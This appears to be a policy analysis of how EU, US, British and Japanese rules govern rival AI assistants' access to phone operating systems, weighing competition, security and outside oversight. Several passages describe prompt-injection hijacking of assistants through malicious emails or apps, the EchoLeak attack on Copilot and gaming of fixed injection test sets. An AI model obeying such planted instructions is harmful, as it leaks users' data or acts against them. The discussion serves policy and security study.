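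Researchers could also get some of the missing evidence from Macs in the EU, where Siri AI and rival assistants now run on the same machines with different kinds of access. They could try the same attacks on both, and the results would be more informative than further press statements.

### The case for competition

Scott Morton argues that because most people carry one phone, an AI company that can't reach them through it has no other way to reach them nearly as well. If only Gemini can answer a wake word, look through the user's apps and act in them, people will choose it even if another company's model is better.

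Scott Morton sees the history of web search repeating itself. In 2024 an American court found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying Apple about 36% of the resulting search revenue to be the default on its devices. Rivals got too few searches to learn from, so they couldn't improve. AI assistants also improve with use, so Gemini's lead could grow quickly, and a competition case might take ten years to correct it. Scott Morton therefore prefers to open the functions early, and wants a separate investigation of Apple's agreement to base its models on Gemini.

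Scott Morton also has three replies to Apple's privacy argument. One is that users themselves ask for an assistant that reads their email. That is true of the assistant they chose, but they didn't ask for one that a criminal can hijack. Another is that Apple has already let Google provide AI on iPhones. But Apple runs its Gemini-based models under its own software, which is designed to keep Google from seeing the data. Giving Google's assistant full access to the phone would be quite different. The convincing reply is that Apple could set standards for companies that want access, which is the solution the Commission chose for Android a few weeks later.

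#### The United States, Britain and Japan

American remedies restrict contracts and mostly don't address technical access. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta banned Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google may still pay a phone maker to install Gemini or put it in a prominent place, but in December 2025 Mehta set a one-year limit on agreements that make a search engine or AI app the default. Google and the US government both appealed in early 2026.

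A phone maker in the US can therefore take Google's money for Gemini and still install ChatGPT beside it. But a place on the home screen doesn't let an assistant read other apps. The phone maker would have to grant it special permissions to do that, as ZTE did for Doubao in China.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Apple and Google "strategic market status" in October 2025, which allows the regulator to impose rules on them. In February 2026 it accepted commitments instead, including one from Apple to handle developers' requests for access to iOS functions fairly. Britain has no equivalent of the Android decision.

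Japan's smartphone law, in full force since 18 December 2025, is closer to the DMA. It requires Apple and Google to let other companies use operating system functions as effectively as they do. Unlike the DMA's Article 6(7), it explicitly allows exceptions for cybersecurity, privacy and the protection of children. Apple has since let iPhone users in Japan start another company's voice assistant with the side button. That is far less access than Siri AI has, but it shows that Apple can at least let users call up a rival assistant without waiting for a complete system.

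### Are users safer with one assistant or several?

Apple and Google are right that every additional assistant with deep access gives attackers another way in. *Cloak and Dagger*, an independent 2017 study of Android by Yanick Fratantonio and colleagues, showed that a malicious app needed only two permissions to take over what a user saw and typed, one to draw over other apps and one meant for people with disabilities. None of the 20 people in the user study noticed the attack. A criminal could similarly publish a fake assistant and ask for the powers a real one needs. A consent screen wouldn't stop this, because the victim wants the assistant and expects it to ask for access.

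Other security experts distrust the platform owners' warnings. Bruce Schneier told the US Senate in 2022 that Apple's and Google's security objections to opening their app stores were unfounded and self-serving. He is much more worried about AI agents, and wrote in August 2025 that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure" against prompt injection. If he is right, that is a reason not to give any assistant broad access, including the platform's own.

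How much risk a rival adds depends on whether it replaces the built-in assistant or runs alongside it. In a hypothetical example, the built-in assistant has a 5% chance of a serious security failure in a given year, and a rival has a 2% chance. Switching to the rival lowers a user's risk from 5% to 2%, but using it while leaving the built-in assistant on raises the risk to about 7%, if the failures are independent.

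This is why access for rivals and the ability to turn off the platform's assistant belong together. The Android decision deals with access, but the DMA's uninstall rule may not guarantee that users can turn the assistant off, because it exempts essential apps.

Reserving deep access for a single assistant also has drawbacks. If Gemini handles private data badly, Android users can only switch to another phone, and the main alternative, Apple's assistant, now also depends on models based on Gemini. A company might want to offer an assistant that never uses the cloud, or one that always asks before it sends anything, but it can't build a useful version of either without access to other apps. The choice of model can matter too, since attacks by malicious apps succeeded less often against phone agents using some models than others.

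Competition won't necessarily favour the safer assistant, because people notice immediately if an assistant is slow or asks too many questions but may never find out how well it resists attacks. Companies could compete to remove confirmation prompts. Competition may well bring more innovation, as Scott Morton expects, but that doesn't necessarily mean fewer hijacked assistants.

It would help if certifiers ran the same attacks on every assistant and published the scores. Users could then weigh safety against convenience, and companies that had invested in security could advertise it. The tests would have to include Gemini. The July decision lets Google demand certificates from its rivals, but the Commission's description of the scheme doesn't require one for Gemini.

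Rival assistants should get the same access as the platform's own, if both have to meet the same conditions. If a function is too dangerous for a well-tested rival, the platform's assistant probably shouldn't have it either. If only the rival fails the test, the platform owner has a good reason to refuse it access and can cite the result instead of asking everyone to trust its judgement.

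## Does the platform owner's control help or hurt outside oversight?

Oversight here means that regulators, researchers and users can find out what an assistant does and get it changed. A platform owner's control tends to make it easier to change the assistant but harder to find out what it does. If a regulator wants Gemini to behave differently on Android, it knows which company to order, and Google can send the change to a very large number of phones. But Google also decides how much outsiders can learn about Gemini, so they may not be able to tell whether it needs changing.

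### One company to hold responsible

Suppose a regulator decides that no assistant may send money without asking the phone's owner. Apple and Google could build that rule into their operating systems, where it would apply to every assistant, including ones the regulator has never heard of. Otherwise, the regulator would have to find and check each assistant separately, and some of their makers would be in countries where it has no power. The Android decision uses this advantage, since the European Commission says Google can't shift the work onto the companies that make Android phones.

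A platform owner could also make every assistant on its system keep the same kind of log. Chung and Badhe propose a log format for organisations that manage many devices. Each entry records the software version, the policy in force, the type of task and a coded label for whoever received data, but not the messages. An investigator could compare devices' logs from before and after an update to look for recipients that appear only afterwards. Devices that send no records count as missing rather than safe. Chung and Badhe haven't tried this on real devices, and on phones it would probably need the platform owner's cooperation.

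The same control can help governments restrict people's access to information. In 2025 Apple removed 2,045 apps because governments demanded it, 1,213 of them in Russia, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Apple removes such apps only in the country concerned and says it has to follow local law. A government could make similar demands about which questions an assistant may answer or which apps it may open.

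### The record of app review

Apple and Google have checked other companies' apps for many years, so app stores offer the best evidence of how well a platform owner polices software on its system.

Apple and Google block many submissions to their app stores. Apple reviewed about 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected about 2.1 million, or 23%. Google kept more than 1.75 million apps that broke its rules off Google Play that year and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. But these figures don't show how much the reviewers miss. Finding that out requires checking the apps that got through.

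Platon Kotzias, Juan Caballero and Leyla Bilge compared sources of Android apps in a 2021 study of 12 million devices. About 0.6% of apps installed from Google Play were malicious or otherwise unwanted, compared with 3.2% from other app stores. Google Play was still the source of about two thirds of all unwanted installations, because people got most of their apps there.

App store review can miss malicious apps that reach many users. In August 2025, researchers found 77 malicious apps on Google Play with 19 million installations, in a case involving the banking trojan Anatsa, according to heise online's *Google*. Fraudulent apps also get past Apple's review from time to time, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026).

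Reviewers also have to judge what an app is for, which can be harder than recognising malicious code. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) compared parental control apps with known signs of stalkerware, software used to monitor someone secretly. Of 20 apps from outside Google Play, eight matched, and Google's malware scanner failed to flag three of them. Four apps from the store also matched, including Life360, which many families use openly to share their locations, so a match doesn't prove that an app is abusive. An assistant that reads messages raises the same problem, since a carer and a jealous partner might want the same function.

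#### Wrongful removals

It is even harder to say how often the companies remove legitimate apps. Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025. Developers appealed 26,305 times, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6% of the number of appeals. Apple says it had removed most of the apps in these appeals for fraud or illegality.

Other figures look much worse for Apple. According to PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* (2026), Apple received 828 complaints in the EU about removals or reduced visibility during the first half of 2026, and at least partly reversed its decision in 268 cases (32%).

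The two percentages cover different complaints, and neither measures the share of removals that were wrong, because developers choose whether to appeal and Apple judges the appeals itself. Apple also publishes no error rates for its automated tools, arguing that people make the final decisions. That is a poor reason, because Apple could still measure how often the tools mislead those people.

The number of removals is no better as a measure of malware. More than 72,000 of Apple's removals in 2025 were part of a clean-up of outdated apps. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tested methods for finding removed Google Play apps whose "removed" label looked doubtful. Under the strictest standard of proof, apps that the methods jointly questioned were confirmed as malware less than half as often as expected. PPC Land also reports about 260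 million downloads of apps that Apple removed in the first half of 2026, but this is not a count of infections.

Apple's brief removal of Telegram from the App Store in August 2026 shows that a platform owner's control is powerful but blunt. Apple told 9to5Mac that it had found child sexual abuse material in the app, and that it restored Telegram after the developer deleted the material and banned the user who had posted it (*Telegram briefly pulled from the App Store over child sexual abuse material*, 2026). Telegram said that only one user was involved. Few regulators could have got a response so quickly, but for a while nobody in the affected countries could download an app that a very large number of people use lawfully.

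People who already have an app can normally keep using it after Apple removes it from the store. But if Google suspends a rival assistant's access to Android functions, existing users lose those functions at once. A wrongful suspension would therefore do more damage than a wrongful removal, and app stores are not a reliable basis for estimating how often wrongful suspensions would happen.

### What the owner can keep from outsiders

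Google will help certify its rivals' assistants. Outsiders would trust its judgement more easily if they could run the same checks on Gemini, but they need the platform owner's cooperation for many checks.

A platform owner that cooperates with outside researchers can also restrict when they publish. Since 2020, Apple has lent selected researchers special iPhones that let them look deeper into the system than ordinary iPhones do. In return, researchers must report to Apple any flaws they find using the phones, and the original terms let Apple set the publication date. Ben Hawkes, then head of Google's security research team Project Zero, said these restrictions would probably keep the team out, because it normally published flaws after 90 days whether or not the maker had fixed them.

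In 2019 Apple also sued Corellium, a company that sells virtual iPhones, which run on a computer and let researchers pause and inspect the system. American courts largely accepted Corellium's defence that its product made fair use of Apple's software, and the two companies settled in 2023. Apple has been more open with Private Cloud Compute, whose software it publishes for inspection, but it does so voluntarily and could choose differently for its next system.

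Platform owners also design the screens where users make the choices that regulators have won for them. Scott Morton argues that platforms defeated earlier remedies by adding burdensome permissions and warnings, citing Google's treatment of alternative app stores as an example. The final Android measures forbid unnecessarily cumbersome settings and extra friction for users of rival assistants. Someone will still have to decide when a warning is unnecessary, and a good warning about prompt injection might look much like an attempt to scare customers away.

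#### Withholding a feature

A platform owner can also pressure a regulator by withholding a popular feature from the people the regulator serves. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman suspects Apple of doing this with Siri AI in the EU, according to *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026).

This is a journalist's assessment, and Apple hasn't confirmed it. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) also considers Apple's official reason a pretext, but suspects the actual reason is that Siri AI was unfinished and lacked many languages. It argues that Apple could have launched in the EU without some functions, as Google does with Gemini. An unfinished product can't be the whole explanation, since Apple released Siri AI on Macs in the EU. By 2 November, mobiFlip described the outlook as "optimistic".

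Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, reports that the Commission's spokesperson compared an exemption for Apple to a police officer letting a driver ignore the speed limit. The comparison leaves out Apple's strongest option, which is to withhold the product. A company has to be free to do that, and regulators should want it to if an assistant really is unsafe. But only a company with a very large number of customers can make a regulator unpopular by withholding a product. Unless the company publishes its technical reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is being cautious or putting pressure on the regulator.

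### Fire alarms and police patrols

In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines samples of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the information and procedures they need to complain, and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, which took less effort and often worked better.

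In a July 2026 analysis, Wolters Kluwer applies this distinction to Android. It argues that the Commission's April draft relied more on fire alarms, and that the final measures moved towards police patrols in two ways.

The Commission cut the kinds of report for which Google must automatically supply a public version from five to one. The draft required public versions of an initial report, monthly reports, six-monthly reports, a report before each function's release, and a final report on each function, each supplied when the report was due. Under the final measures, Google must supply a public version of the final report on each function, and of the others only if the Commission asks. A company that makes a rival assistant might therefore not discover that Google has built a function badly until Google has finished it.

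The Commission also dropped several requirements for particular APIs, which are defined sets of commands through which one program uses another. Under the draft, Google would have had to create or open an API that let other companies install their own sound models for wake words. Under the final text, Google only has to provide "the ability" to do this.

A documented API makes it easier for outsiders to check Google's work. A developer can send the same command to 50 phones, time the responses and compare them with what Google promised, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. If no API is specified, Google can provide the function in several ways, some of them poorly documented, and the Commission has to work out from the phones' behaviour whether rivals get as much access as Gemini. Wolters Kluwer doubts that the Commission has enough staff for this.

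The analysis probably overstates the change a little. Wolters Kluwer published it six days after the decision, before the Commission had released its full reasoning. Google still has a general duty to provide well-documented APIs where relevant, and a few functions still require specific ones. Google also has to let developers test its solutions before they offer them to users. Developers can still warn about problems, but they will have less published information to rely on.

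Neither kind of oversight is enough for assistants. Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, works only if someone notices the problem. The BBC could complain about Apple's false headlines because readers saw them, but almost nobody would have noticed the EchoLeak attack on Copilot, which at most displayed a broken image. Even people who notice a problem may not complain. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* records only 48 complaints in the year to July 2025 from businesses in the EU whose apps or accounts Apple had restricted. The number may be low because few businesses had a grievance, or because few expected Apple to reverse its decision.

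Inspectors with access to the software and its logs can look for faults that users never see. But they can examine only a few functions at a time, and an update may change the assistant the week after they leave.

### Can a fixed test show that an agent is safe?

The best reply to Wolters Kluwer is that fixed tests can't capture all the risks of AI agents. A test can show that a rival's wake word responds as fast as Gemini's, but not that an assistant will resist the next malicious email, because the attacker can write a new one. If the Commission published 500 malicious emails as the official test, every company would train its assistant to ignore those 500, and a perfect score would reveal little about how the assistant handles others.

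Chung and Badhe also warn that testing an assistant only from the outside can give false assurance. Testers who never catch it using forbidden data may still not know what it could have reached.

Wolters Kluwer criticises the certification conditions for having no measurable standard. But it explains them by saying that the Commission sees agents as riskier than headphones, which partly supports this reply. The Commission also has a practical reason for flexibility. It expects Google to keep changing these functions, and a rule that named one API could become useless if Google moved Gemini to another.

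These are good reasons to let experts use their judgement about safety. They don't justify dropping simple tests of equal access, which can run alongside that judgement, or showing the public fewer reports. Outsiders can't repeat an inspector's judgement the way they can repeat a fixed test, so they need more information about how the inspector reached it. Google could leave its legitimate secrets, including details that would help attackers, out of the public versions of the reports.

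### What outsiders can check today

The table compares the main ways outsiders can examine the three companies' systems. The entries on rewards describe the published rules as of late 2025.

| | Apple | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published code | Private Cloud Compute software, with readable source code for some parts | Most of Android's core, but not Gemini | Little of Windows or Copilot |
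| Devices for research | Special iPhones for selected researchers; ordinary Macs | Pixel phones that owners can unlock | Ordinary Windows PCs |
| Rewards for reporting prompt injection | No category of its own | Yes, if it causes harmful actions or leaks data | Yes for Copilot, if it affects someone other than the attacker |
| Public log of released software | Yes, for Private Cloud Compute | Yes, for Pixel system software | No known log for Copilot or Recall |
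| Incident disclosure | Lists of security fixes | Android security bulletins | Security advisories, including some for cloud services |

Apple gives outsiders the most help in checking a cloud system. Chung and Badhe rate what it provides for Private Cloud Compute as stronger evidence than a privacy policy. They add that a research environment shows only that a test is possible, and that somebody has to run the test to learn how the system behaves. Apple's assistant on the iPhone is harder to examine because the phone is so closed.

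Microsoft publishes little code, but researchers could examine Recall on their own PCs without Microsoft's help or permission. That freedom can matter more for outside oversight than a company's transparency programme.

Android is partly open to outside inspection. utzcoz used its source code to describe the checks on structured actions and screen automation in detail. But Google decides when to publish that code, and in January 2026 it announced it would do so only twice a year. Researchers may therefore be reading code that is months older than the software on a new phone. The code also doesn't show how Gemini, which runs largely on Google's servers, will respond to a malicious message.

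Rewards give researchers a reason to look for flaws and to report them to the company instead of selling them. The conditions on prompt injection are mostly sensible, since tricking an assistant into insulting its user isn't a security breach. But researchers usually have to keep quiet until the company has fixed the flaw, so a reward programme may do more to get flaws fixed than to inform users.

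None of the three companies regularly publishes how often its assistant obeys malicious instructions or sends something to the wrong person. Security bulletins list software flaws, and an assistant misreading a request may not count as one. Users can check some of what happened on their own device, but they can't tell how many other people had the same problem.

EU law already gives outsiders better access to another part of Apple's business, the App Store. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, an independent auditor examines the store every year, and Apple publishes the results along with its own assessment of the store's risks. Apple's *European Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that researchers vetted by national authorities can request internal data to study those risks. The law combines the two kinds of oversight, because auditors inspect the company and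 outsiders get enough information to raise complaints.

These duties cover the store but not Siri AI. Extending them to system-level assistants would let vetted researchers request injection test results, error reports and records of what changed in each update. Apple would still control Siri AI, but researchers could also count its mistakes. Their requests would need strict limits on personal data, since a useful log of an assistant's mistakes could contain other people's messages.
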